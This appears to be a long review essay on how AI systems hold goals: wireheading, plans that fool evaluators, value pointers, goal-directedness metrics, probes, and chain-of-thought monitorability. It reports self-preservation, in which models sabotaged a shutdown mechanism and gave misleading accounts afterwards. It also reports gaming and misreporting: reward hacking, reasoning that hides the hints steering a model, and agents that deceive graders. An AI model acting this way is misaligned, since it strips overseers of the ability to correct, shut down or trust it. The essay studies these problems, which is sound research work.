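The first robot rewrites itself, and the second makes coffee. Tom Everitt and colleagues recommend the second arrangement in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), in which an agent simulates the states each policy would lead to and scores them with its current or initial reward function. Abram Demski, a researcher on agent foundations, similarly distinguishes agents that predict what their evaluation procedure will later output from agents that apply the procedure now to the futures they predict.

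In a 1954 experiment, rats neglected to eat when they could press a bar that sent current into the reward centres of their brains. Researchers call this *wireheading*, and also use the term for machines that seize control of their own reward. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, explains why he doesn't become addicted to methamphetamine. He predicts that as an addict he would stop caring about his health and his wife. He cares about both now, so he counts this as a bad result, however satisfied he might be as an addict.

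He had also proved in the earlier paper that an agent that judges by present standards will not change its utility function. The proof assumes that the agent changes itself only when the change is strictly better, that it discounts the future at a constant rate, and that the environment can't read or write its program. The last assumption excludes most ways a person or another machine might interfere.

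Judging by present standards can also make an agent resist correction. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt et al., 2019) describes an agent that gathers rocks and diamonds. Its initial reward function favours rocks, and it takes into account that its later actions will follow whatever reward function it has by then. Its best policy is to avoid the user, stay away from the reward function's parameters, and gather rocks. The agent doesn't delude itself, but a user who had wanted diamonds all along would have trouble correcting it. A variant that plans as if it would always act on its present function has no reason to protect that function, though it might still alter it by accident.

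The rule about present standards applies to goals, not to beliefs. An agent can't decide whether to adopt a more accurate model by using its present model to predict what will happen if it does. As Hibbard says, it has to choose the model that best explains its history. If a robot chose the model of the kitchen that predicted the most coffee, it would again be maximising its later belief.

### Plans that fool the evaluator

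Fixing the standard of evaluation doesn't help if the agent's aim is to get a high score from it. Alex Turner made this argument in 2022 about AI designs in which an *actor* proposes plans and a *grader* rates them. Suppose the grader estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce. An actor that wants the highest possible rating is not trying to make diamonds. It would prefer a plan that produces none but misleads the grader into predicting a billion over a plan that would produce a million.

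The actor can fool the evaluator without tampering with anything. In one of Turner's examples, a plan's rating is the one Albert Einstein would have given it after thinking about it for a while. Nobody can alter Einstein's judgement now, but an actor could still search for a plan that would have fooled him. Similarly, a kitchen robot with no access to its counter or memory might find a plan that confuses its evaluator into predicting 1,000 cups.

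Turner compares two imaginary versions of a child whose mother wants him to work hard at school. One version cares about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work, which gives him a reason to look for ways to deceive her. The other cares about working hard. When he hears his friends discussing a video game before class, he predicts that he will daydream through mathematics if he stays, so he walks away. He evaluates plans as he goes, but he isn't aiming for a high evaluation.

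Turner's argument is about what the finished agent is trying to do, and he doesn't object to every use of ratings during training. He is about 95% confident that developers won't train a grader that can withstand an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter than the actor. These figures are his judgement, and he offers no experiment to support them.

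### What an agent evaluates with

A sceptic could say that the second child is in the same position as the first. The child can't compare plans with the future itself, so he compares them with his idea of it and picks the one that looks best. Hibbard concedes that utility would ideally depend on the actual state of the environment, but that it is impossible to compute it this way. Even the robot that makes real coffee chooses its plan because an internal calculation gives 10 for one plan and 0 for the other, so it might seem to be maximising the result of that calculation, just as the first robot maximises a counter.

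The reply is that the tool an agent uses to evaluate something is different from the thing it evaluates. A carpenter who needs a two-metre shelf can only tell its length with a tape measure, but she is evaluating the shelf. If someone offers to reprint the tape so that a shorter shelf measures two metres, she refuses, because the shelf would still not fit. The robot uses its calculation in the same way. When it considers the plan "change my model so that it predicts 1,000 cups", it uses its present model to evaluate the plan, and that model predicts an empty kitchen.

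This is the distinction between content and vehicle, applied to evaluation. The calculation is a physical process inside the robot (the vehicle), but it is about cups (the content). The two robots also behave differently if the counter develops a fault and counts every cup twice. The robot that wants real coffee will give up some time to repair the counter, since an accurate count helps it decide when to make more, whereas the robot that maximises the counter reading will give up time to protect the fault.

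An agent that cares about real coffee can still make mistakes. Hibbard gives the example of a man who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair. The man doesn't want to be deceived, and his mistake frustrates his goal. A wider search can also make mistakes more common. Suppose the robot compares 1,000 plans that would each make 10 cups, and its predictions are too high or too low by random amounts. The plan with the highest prediction is almost certainly one it has overestimated, even though it never looked for an overestimate.

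Shah used a similar point to question Turner's conclusion. An AI system that cares about diamonds might look for cheaper ways to manufacture them and find one that introduces a few impurities. It then has to decide how impure a diamond can be and still count as a diamond, and as it searches for efficiency it will tend to find weaknesses in its concept of a diamond. Turner answered that such an agent wants to avoid these errors, whereas an agent that wants high ratings seeks them out.

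Turner is right about this difference, but it doesn't settle which design is safer. Shah points out that somebody still has to give the agent the right goal. The mother might accidentally produce a child who values difficulty, and who takes increasingly hard courses and gets worse marks as a result. Developers might reward an AI system for pictures of diamonds that they mistake for real ones, and it could then pursue pictures as its actual goal. Shah thinks one has to compare how far each design is likely to end up from the intended goal. An AI system that aimed at Shah's considered evaluations might end up closer than one with a slightly wrong goal of its own.

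### Pointing at what people value

John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* asks how to give an AI system the right goal when people can't observe most of what they care about. He imagines an AI that tries to learn what he wants by showing him pictures of possible worlds and asking him to rank them. In one world, a genocide is quietly taking place in an obscure country. Unless the AI already knows that this is important enough to point out, he probably won't notice it in the pictures, and will rank that world about level with an otherwise similar one, even though he would prefer the world without the genocide.

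Wentworth's explanation is that human values depend on *latent variables*, which people infer using their models of the world and don't observe directly. Another person's happiness is one example. *The pointers problem distilled* explains that an AI relying only on people's rankings would optimise their *estimates* of how well their values are satisfied. It would treat suffering that people couldn't see as acceptable.

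Such an AI need not delude itself. It could have an excellent model of the world and a goal about something outside itself, namely what people will say when they see the pictures. The AI would then have put people in the position of the robot with the altered memory.

Demski's follow-up post, also titled *The Pointers Problem*, separates several related problems that readers had treated as one. He emphasises that the things people care about are variables in their own models, yet people care about the actual state of those things rather than their estimates of it. An AI therefore has to work out what in the world the estimates are estimates of, rather than simply copy them. This is difficult because the human variable may not correspond to any variable in the AI's model, or to anything physical. The person may also never have estimated it, since people form most opinions only when they need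 them, and the available evidence may not determine its value.

Hibbard's agent faces this problem when it searches its model for John Smith's health, and Hibbard assumes it has some algorithm for finding the match. Even if an AI's model contained an accurate variable for John Smith's health among millions of others, a designer would still need a way to pick it out and connect it to the AI's choices.

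### When the model of the world changes

Even a goal connected to the right variable can lose that connection if the agent replaces its model. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an *ontological crisis*. He imagines an agent that learned classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. It then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in its model at all. The agent can then no longer use its old definition to tell which states of the world are good.

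A designer can avoid the crisis by defining the goal entirely in terms of what the agent perceives, since its sensors stay the same when its model changes. AIXI does this by maximising its reward signal. De Blanc rejects the idea because designers care about the environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy for it. An agent with such a goal would keep it through every change of model, but would also use the delusion box.

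De Blanc proposes that the agent translate its goal instead. He constructs a mapping φ, which gives, for each state s in the new model, the probability that it corresponds to each state s′ in the old one. The new utility function is then

U_new(s) = Σ φ(s′ | s) × U_old(s′),

with the sum taken over the old states. To find φ, a program looks for a pair of mappings, one in each direction, that let each model imitate the other as closely as possible. The two models should agree about what each action leads to and about what the agent will observe.

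He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places. The best mapping the program found in ten runs was roughly this:

| New place | Corresponding old place |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
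| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The translated utility function gives 1 to the new right end and 0 everywhere else, as most people would expect. This case is easy because the agent can see the right end. If its goal had been to stand in the second of the four places, the same mapping would give 1 to the new second place and about 0.5 to the third. It isn't obvious that the middle of the corridor should be half as good, or any good at all.

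De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It applies only to models that have a finite number of states and share the same actions and observations, and it needs too much computation for large models. It also matches states by their role in prediction, which may have little to do with why the agent wanted them. For the architect who learns that her cathedral's saint never lived, the nearest match might be the medieval forger who invented him, since the forger accounts for the same documents. She is unlikely to want a cathedral in honour of the forger, who had none of the qualities she valued in the saint. De Blanc suggests studying how people reinterpret their values in such cases, partly because an AI system meant to serve those values would also have to reinterpret them when its model changed.

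## Detecting goals from behaviour and from internal states

Developers who want an AI system to pursue a certain outcome need a way to check that it does. Most behavioural methods start from Daniel Dennett's idea about what justifies attributing a goal to anything.

### The intentional stance

A chess player who knows nothing about a program's code can still expect it to capture an undefended queen. The player assumes the program wants to win and can see that the capture helps. Dennett calls this way of predicting a system the *intentional stance*. It is most useful when a system is too complicated to predict from its physics or its design.

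In Dennett's view, a goal attribution needs no justification beyond predictive success. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) takes him to mean roughly that no fact independent of observers settles whether a system is a goal-directed agent. We can only ask how well the description fits. Two observers could therefore attribute different goals to the same system and both be right, if each attribution predicts well in its own context.

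### How well a goal predicts behaviour

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) used causal influence diagrams to quantify Dennett's idea. They defined a decision as goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that we can predict the decision well by assuming it optimises that function.

In the main example, a mouse stands between two squares. Cheese is on the left or right with equal probability, and the mouse can tell which. Suppose it goes to the cheese 80% of the time.

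The hypothesis that the mouse wants cheese has to allow for mistakes, or a single wrong turn would refute it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of success the mouse could have, and for each level they take the most random policy that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse except how well it does. For a single decision, these policies have the form

π_β(d | s) = exp(β × E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β × E[U | d′, s]),

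where s is the position of the cheese, d is the direction the mouse takes, and the sum runs over every direction d′ it could take. The number β measures how reliably the mouse picks the better option. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always goes to the cheese. If getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1, then β = ln 2 gives 2 / (2 + ½) = 0.8, which matches the mouse.

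The measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* or MEG, compares the best of these predictions with a random guess among the n options:

MEG = max over β of E[log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n)].

If the agent makes several decisions, their terms are added up. For the mouse, using logarithms to base 2,

MEG = 0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 1 ≈ 0.28 bits.

A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 1 bit, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that chose at random would score 0. The score measures evidence against random choice. If the mouse went to the cheese in 16 of 20 choices, this record would be about 47 times as probable under the 80% policy as under random choice.

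A mouse that always avoided the cheese would also score 1 bit, because a negative β predicts its behaviour perfectly. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score. An agent always scores 0 for a utility function whose value its decisions can't affect.

An observer who doesn't know the utility function can search for the one that gives the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in a small grid beside a cliff, widening the goal region from one square to as many as four. The best policy's score for the actual reward fell, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. Its score for the best-fitting utility function stayed higher. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a utility function rewarding only those squares predicted its route better than the real reward did.

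MEG also has trouble separating means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if the mouse's choices affect whether it eats only by affecting where it ends up, it must score at least as high for its final position as for eating. They see this as an advantage because an observer can find evidence of a long-term goal without waiting for the outcome. But the score alone wouldn't show that the mouse cares about food rather than that corner of the grid.

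The observer also has to choose which variables the utility function may depend on. If these include the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, for the same reason Shah's twitching creature maximises something. Measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would therefore tell us little. If the observer leaves out the variable the agent cares about, the score may be misleadingly low.

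The situations in which an agent is observed also matter. In the CoinRun training levels, the coin was always beside the right-hand wall, so an agent that just ran right would have scored well for collecting coins. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that testing how behaviour changes under interventions might separate such accidental goals from real ones.

### Whether a model uses the abilities it has

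A mouse might miss the cheese because it doesn't want it much or because it has a poor sense of smell. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_able − R_random).

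R_actual is the model's average result, R_random is the average result of acting at random, and R_able is what the model would achieve if it fully used its abilities.

If the mouse's nose is right only 80% of the time, going to the cheese 80% of the time is the best it can do, and its score is (0.8 − 0.5) / (0.8 − 0.5) = 1. If its nose is perfect, the same behaviour scores (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. An observer who recorded only the cheese's position and the mouse's direction would calculate a MEG of 0.28 bits in both cases.

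Everitt and colleagues tested eight language models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a simulated world of toy blocks. In one task, the model was given three to five blocks of unknown height and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It could measure any block as often as it liked, but each reading contained a random error of about 10%. To find out how well each model could measure, they separately asked it for the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 towers, each time applying a recorded error to each block's height and stacking the two blocks that seemed tallest. The average height of these towers gave R_able.

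In another task, the model knew the blocks' heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as close in height as possible. In a third, it also had to build the towers, while 20% of its actions went wrong at random and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted it. The last task combined all these demands.

Most models did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, with shortfalls small enough to be due to chance. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take multiple measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers without taking more. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o could build a specified arrangement almost perfectly, but did no better than the other models when they also had to choose the arrangement.

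The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score measures something fairly stable about them. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but a large gap remained even with encouragement. When the researchers led the Gemini models through the subtasks one by one in a single long conversation, the models generally did better than on the whole task, so text length doesn't fully explain the gap. All these models date from spring 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

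The method assumes that a model tries harder at a small task than at a large one. If a model is careless at both, the researchers will underestimate its abilities and overestimate its goal-directedness. The score also covers only the goal in the prompt, so a low score could reflect a competing goal. For example, Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained a model to keep its output short, which conflicts with measuring every block ten times.

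### Reading activations

Researchers often look for such competing goals more directly with a *probe*, a small model trained to predict some fact from another network's activations.

Xu and Rivera used probes to look for goal-directedness in general. They reasoned that a goal-directed policy should be close to the best one for some *sparse* reward function, one that gives reward in only a few situations, because earning such rewards takes planning ahead. To approximate sparse rewards in a language model, they trained versions of LLaMA-2-7B on maths problems, some with a training signal for only one random token (a word or piece of a word) in each text and others with a signal for every token.

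A classifier learned to tell the two kinds apart from their activations. It also worked on models trained with a different set of maths problems, and it placed models trained with a signal for ten tokens between the two kinds. The results, which Xu and Rivera call preliminary, show that the training signal leaves a recognisable trace. We can call that trace goal-directedness only if we accept that a sparser signal makes a model more goal-directed. The classifier also doesn't identify any particular goal.

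*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines a network that looks for cheese in mazes and identifies 11 channels, each a grid of activations, that seemed to track where the cheese was. Editing these channels to mark a different square made the agent more likely to go there. Editing one channel gave an average score of 0.647 in 13×13 mazes, and editing all 11 gave 0.695, where the score measures how likely the agent is to follow the path to the chosen square. Moving the real cheese had a stronger effect, so the network probably had other ways of tracking it.

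### A language model's map of a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, from February 2026, combines behavioural tests with probes. The agent was GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI. It received a grid as text, with symbols for walls, open squares, its own position and the goal. Its instructions were to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. It chose one move at a time and could always see the whole grid. The researchers generated 300 grids, from 7×7 to 15×15 squares and from fully open to maze-like, and ran the agent ten times on each.

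The agent made fewer optimal moves on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the agent wasn't relying on a habit such as moving down and to the right.

Some grids also contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When there was no door, and so no use for the key, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. When two paths were equally short and only one had a key on it, the agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. The researchers suspect that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games.

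To find out what the model represented, they recorded its activations just before it began its written reasoning. They trained a probe to predict what was in a square from these activations and the square's coordinates. Applying the probe to every square produced a map. The probe was right about roughly 70% of squares overall and 75.7% on 11×11 grids. A simpler, linear probe was right about only 39.1% on the same grids, so the model doesn't seem to store the information in a form that is easy to extract.

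The maps were blurred. The probe recognised 83–99% of goal squares and 72–100% of the agent's positions, depending on grid size, but it also gave those labels to neighbouring squares. The most likely square for each was on average less than two steps from the true one, even on the largest grids. The probe often missed walls. Its overall accuracy fell from 75% before the model's written reasoning to 60% afterwards.

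The researchers then judged the agent's moves against its own decoded map as well as the real grid:

| Grid size | Moves optimal on the real grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Mistakes that were optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9×9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11×11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13×13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15×15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

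On average, 57.9% of the agent's mistakes on the real grid would have been optimal moves if the decoded map had been correct. The researchers conclude that inaccurate maps, rather than a lack of goal-directedness, explain a substantial share of its failures.

That is plausible, but the figure probably overstates the share. On most maps, one or two of the four directions are optimal, so even a random move would often fit a wrong map. The real grid also predicted the agent's moves slightly better than the decoded maps did. Of the moves that looked like mistakes on the decoded maps, between 61.1% and 86.6% were optimal on the real grid, depending on its size. The model therefore seems to have had better information than the probe recovered. The researchers suggest that keeping only the most likely squares discards the model's uncertainty. When they considered several likely positions, the maps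 fitted the moves better than the real grid did, although allowing more positions also makes it easier to find a fit.

They also trained a decoder to predict the agent's next ten moves from its activations. Using activations from before the written reasoning, the decoder got the first move right 41.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Using activations from after the reasoning, it got the first move right 66.5% of the time. With the earlier activations, it got all of the first five moves right only 7.3% of the time, but guessing would succeed about 0.1% of the time. The activations therefore contained some information about a plan, and the reasoning seems to have shifted them towards the next move.

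All of this evidence comes from one model, run at low reasoning effort in a simple environment. The researchers also tried hiding parts of the grid, but the model kept backtracking and walking towards known dead ends. A larger model, GPT-5.1-Thinking, made the same errors. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models lacked ability or goal-directedness, so they left these grids out.

### Reading beliefs and desires from a network

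The decoded map shows where the goal square is, but an agent can know where something is without wanting to get there. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers need to read a system's *propositional attitudes*, such as believing that it is raining or wanting it to rain.

Many interpretability methods identify only which concepts are active in a network. Chalmers points out that the concepts "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether the system represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even finding a complete proposition isn't enough to identify a goal, because the system might believe that a war has broken out, want one to break out, or only be supposing that one has. Chalmers observes that existing work has paid little attention to attitudes other than belief and knowledge.

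In the long term, he proposes *thought logging*, which means building systems that record an AI system's most relevant attitudes over time. He distinguishes currently active attitudes, which a neural network would encode in its activations, from standing ones, which it would encode in its weights. A log of activations could therefore miss an inactive goal, such as the architect's goal while she sleeps.

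Chalmers compares the task to a problem the philosopher David Lewis posed in 1974, which was how to work out what a man called Karl believes, desires and means by his words, given all the physical facts about him. Donald Davidson had posed a similar problem a year earlier, but allowed the interpreter to use only behaviour. Researchers who study neural networks are closer to the situation Lewis described, since they can record every activation, but they still need a rule for inferring desires from activations.

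Chalmers uses a broader sense of "attitude" to avoid arguing about whether AI systems have minds. Even a thermostat can have attitudes in this sense, since it can represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and aim at 70. Its goal and belief are easy to tell apart because it has a dial for one and a sensor for the other, but nobody has labelled the parts of a language model in this way.

### Whether there is anything objective to measure

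In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Several of their examples challenge MEG. If there is no cheese in the grid, every route is equally good, so a mouse looking for cheese behaves no differently from one wandering about. The two mice also behave alike if a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They say that whether the mouse counts as pursuing the black hole depends on how somebody chooses to model the situation.

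If utility depends only on whether the mouse gets the cheese or reaches the black hole, MEG is 0 in both cases, because the mouse's choice makes no difference. Rajcic and Søgaard object that all behaviour then gets the same score, and so counts as equally goal-directed towards the missing cheese. But MacDermott and colleagues treat the score as a measure of evidence, and on that reading a grid without cheese provides no evidence. The score of Everitt and colleagues is undefined, because it becomes zero divided by zero. An experimenter can get evidence by putting some cheese in the grid, or by moving the black hole far enough away for the mouse to avoid it.

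A harder problem is how finely to specify a goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Adding a condition to a goal's description gives a narrower goal that may fit the behaviour equally well. In the experiment beside the cliff, a narrower goal predicted the agent's route better than the real one did.

Experiments can separate any two of these goals, for example by offering the mouse bread, but there will always be more pairs to separate. In practice, we need to separate only the goals that would lead to different behaviour where it matters. The developers of a coding agent need to know whether it aims at correct code or at passing tests, but not whether it would still want correct code in a language nobody uses. This makes the problem manageable, but somebody still has to anticipate which differences will matter.

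Other agents complicate the measurement further. If one of two mice walks away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell. To tell which, an observer has to model what each mouse expects the other to do, and the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that failing to measure something doesn't show that it is absent, so this case shows a limit of the models rather than the absence of a goal.

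They also doubt that researchers can find goals by looking inside a system, because different systems can pursue the same outcome in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from the weights which task a network had learned. The classifier did no better than chance, which they take to show that networks don't encode goals directly.

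The experiment is good evidence against a universal detector that could read any network's goal from its weights, but weaker evidence against probes in general. Swapping two units in a network, along with their connections, reorders the weights without changing what the network computes, which makes it hard to read a goal from raw weights. The probes in the grid-world study read activations from a single model, where the same pattern is more likely to mean the same thing each time.

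Rajcic and Søgaard also describe a mouse searching for cheese but aware only of looking for something yellow. Nothing inside this mouse specifies cheese, so someone who examined only its brain would miss part of the goal. The same issue arises with the number on the thermostat's dial. Researchers therefore need to know about a system's surroundings, and perhaps its history, to interpret what they find inside it.

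Their general argument goes back to Dennett. If predictive success is what justifies attributing a goal, then several attributions can be equally justified, and a score measures only how well a system fits a model that somebody chose. This seems right about what the scores mean, but it doesn't make them arbitrary, because two researchers who agree on the variables and the situations will both get 0.28 bits for the mouse, whatever they think about goals in general.

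Rajcic and Søgaard concede that such scores can be useful to people who state their assumptions. They prefer to watch agents in realistic simulations, which can show how persistent an agent is without anyone deciding what its goal is. They admit that people may start using AI agents in ways the simulations didn't cover.

### What a decoded state has to do

A network may never use the information that a probe finds in it, so researchers also have to change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes to match.

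*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tried this with *activation patching*, which copies activations from one run into another. The paper used pairs of 7×7 grids in which either the agent or the goal was in a different place, so that the best moves differed. Copying activations at only one of the three layers tested never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, but copying them at all layers together did. In a control test, where both grids had the same best move, patching left the model's move unchanged in all 144 cases.

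The researchers conclude that the model spreads the relevant information over many layers. They may be right, but copying every layer's activations for the text of a grid is almost the same as showing the model the other grid. The result confirms that the grid affects the move, which was already clear, but doesn't show whether the map that the probe decoded has any influence.

The maze-solving network passed this kind of test, since editing its channels redirected it. But an edit can also redirect an agent by changing its beliefs. Warming a thermostat's sensor with a lamp turns the heating off, just as turning down the dial does. The edited channels tracked where the cheese was, and the network responded to the edits much as it did when the researchers moved the real cheese. The simplest interpretation is that the edits gave it a false belief about the cheese's location. Its goal, if it had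 one, would then be in whatever made it approach the square that the channels marked.

To show they have found a goal representation, researchers would need an edit that changes what the agent pursues but leaves its beliefs about the world unchanged. Suppose they edit an internal state of the grid-world agent, and it starts walking to the key instead of the goal square. They could ask it where the key and the goal square are, or decode its map again. If it still locates both correctly, but goes to the key from any starting point and finds a way around new walls, the edit has probably changed its goal. If it now places the goal square where the key is, the edit has changed a belief. If it moves left more often, wherever the key is, the edit has changed only a habit of movement.

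## What a language model's written reasoning shows about its goals

Written reasoning is easier to interpret than activations because it is already in words, but the same words can fit different goals. Suppose someone tells a coding agent to fix a bug, and the agent writes, "The test looks wrong, so I'll edit it." The agent might care about correct code and think the test is mistaken, or it might only want the tests to pass.

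### Text, computation, plan and goal

Written reasoning is always text that the model outputs. It may also be a step in the model's computation, a report of its plan, and evidence of its goal, but it can be a step in the computation without reporting the plan, and it can report the plan without being evidence of the goal.

A model can output an argument that has no effect on its answer. Researchers test whether the text is a step in the computation by changing it and seeing whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments on Anthropic's Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, added mistakes to it or paraphrased it. If someone replaces "6 × 17 = 102" with "6 × 17 = 112" and the model still gives the right total for a bill, either it corrected the mistake or its answer did not depend on that line.

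A line of written reasoning can affect the answer without containing a plan. For example, "6 × 17 = 102" may help the model work out the bill, but it doesn't describe what the model will do next. When a model does write down a plan, it may not follow it. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should measure its blocks several times, then built its towers without doing so.

Even an accurate report of a plan may be poor evidence of a goal. A sentence is strong evidence for one goal over another only if the model would be much more likely to write it when it had that goal. Suppose an agent that aims at passing tests would write "I'll edit the test" in 60% of runs, and an agent that aims at correct code would write it in 50%. The sentence then favours the first goal by only 1.2 to 1. If the agent adds, "The code is still wrong, but nobody will check," the ratio might be 30 to 1, because an agent that aimed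 at correct code would hardly ever write that.

A model also might not mean anything by its words. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) discuss the view that language models are cultural technologies like photocopiers or printing presses. They argue that even new text from a model could inherit its meaning from text that people wrote. "I want to finish this task" would then be a meaningful English sentence even if nothing in the model wanted anything. Lederman and Mahowald also raise a difficulty for this view, which they call the novel reference problem. But the view's defenders at least show that understanding a model's sentence about wanting something is not enough to establish that the model wants it.

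### Hints that models use without mentioning them

Researchers call written reasoning *faithful* if it accurately represents how the model reached its answer. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured one option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. In these cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%, averaged over six kinds of hint.

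They also trained models in environments that rewarded wrong answers and included hints pointing to them. The models learned to choose those answers on more than 99% of the questions, but in five of the six environments they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Someone who read only the reasoning would often have thought the model was trying to answer correctly.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a similar test on three small models, with the prefix "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is" followed by an option the model had not originally chosen. The paper argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, the professor's opinion might lead a model to think of real considerations in favour of option B, write them down and choose B because of them. The reasoning would be incomplete, but it would still be a step in the computation.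 The paper also warns against relying on a text search for the hint, because a model can mention a hint that had no influence on it.

This is a fair criticism of using omitted hints to measure faithfulness. It is less reassuring for someone who wants to know a model's goal, since the missing cause may be what they need. *Lie to Me* cites work that separates faithfulness from *monitorability*, roughly how well a reader can detect what matters about the model's behaviour. That work found that reasoning can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because it omits key factors. An unfaithful explanation can also still help a monitor. For example, if a model falsely claims that someone told it to disable a safeguard, a monitor can still catch the behaviour.

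Faithfulness and monitorability both vary between models. *Lie to Me* describes an experiment in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than their non-reasoning counterparts, although the experiment used only hints that appealed to the models' tendency to please. Monitorability varied sharply between model families. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports that several OpenAI researchers co-authored a mid-2025 paper that called such monitoring valuable but "fragile".

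### Concepts a model could put into words

A model may omit a hint from its reasoning because it doesn't write down everything it could report, or because it can't report that part of its processing. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) describes a method that may help to tell which, by looking for internal representations that a model is ready to express.

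The researchers' tool, the *Jacobian lens*, is named after the Jacobian, a table of how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (Bownds, 2026) explains that the tool measures an activation's average causal effect on the model's eventual outputs across many contexts, which identifies the concepts that the activation makes the model ready to put into words. The researchers call the resulting set of representations the *J-space*.

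They compare it to the *global workspace*, which some neuroscientists believe makes a small part of the brain's activity available for report and deliberate reasoning while the rest stays automatic. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of a person who can describe a plan to go shopping but not how their brain adjusts their posture. In a model, the J-space lies in a band of intermediate layers, according to the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*

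If most of a model's processing is outside the J-space, honest reasoning could still leave out some of what steers the model. One could apply the lens to cases in which a model used a hint without mentioning it. The model could have mentioned a hint that was in the J-space, but it may have had no way to report one that wasn't.

The lens alone doesn't identify goals. Chalmers's objection to lists of active concepts also applies to it, since "shutdown" could be ready for expression in a model whose goal is to avoid being shut down or in one whose input merely contains the word.

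### Why some models resisted shutdown

*Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) describes an experiment by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, on a possible goal of self-preservation. Models received a series of simple maths problems and, partway through, a notice that their computer would shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of the first 100 runs.

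The researchers then added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down". Three OpenAI models still sabotaged the mechanism in some runs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time. Critics objected that the instructions conflicted, because a model that shut down couldn't finish the problems. The Palisade team tried four clearer prompts, the strictest of which gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction". Resistance became less common, but OpenAI's models still often resisted. Codex-mini prevented shutdown in 47% of runs even when instructed to allow it with the task unfinished.

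OpenAI did not let outsiders read these models' reasoning, so the researchers asked the models to explain themselves afterwards. Many said they had needed to finish the task. Some said they had ignored the instruction to allow shutdown because it came from the user and the developer's instructions had priority. The researchers tested this explanation by moving the instruction into the developer's part of the prompt. If the explanation were right, sabotage should have become rarer. It became more common, so the explanation was apparently wrong, though plausible.

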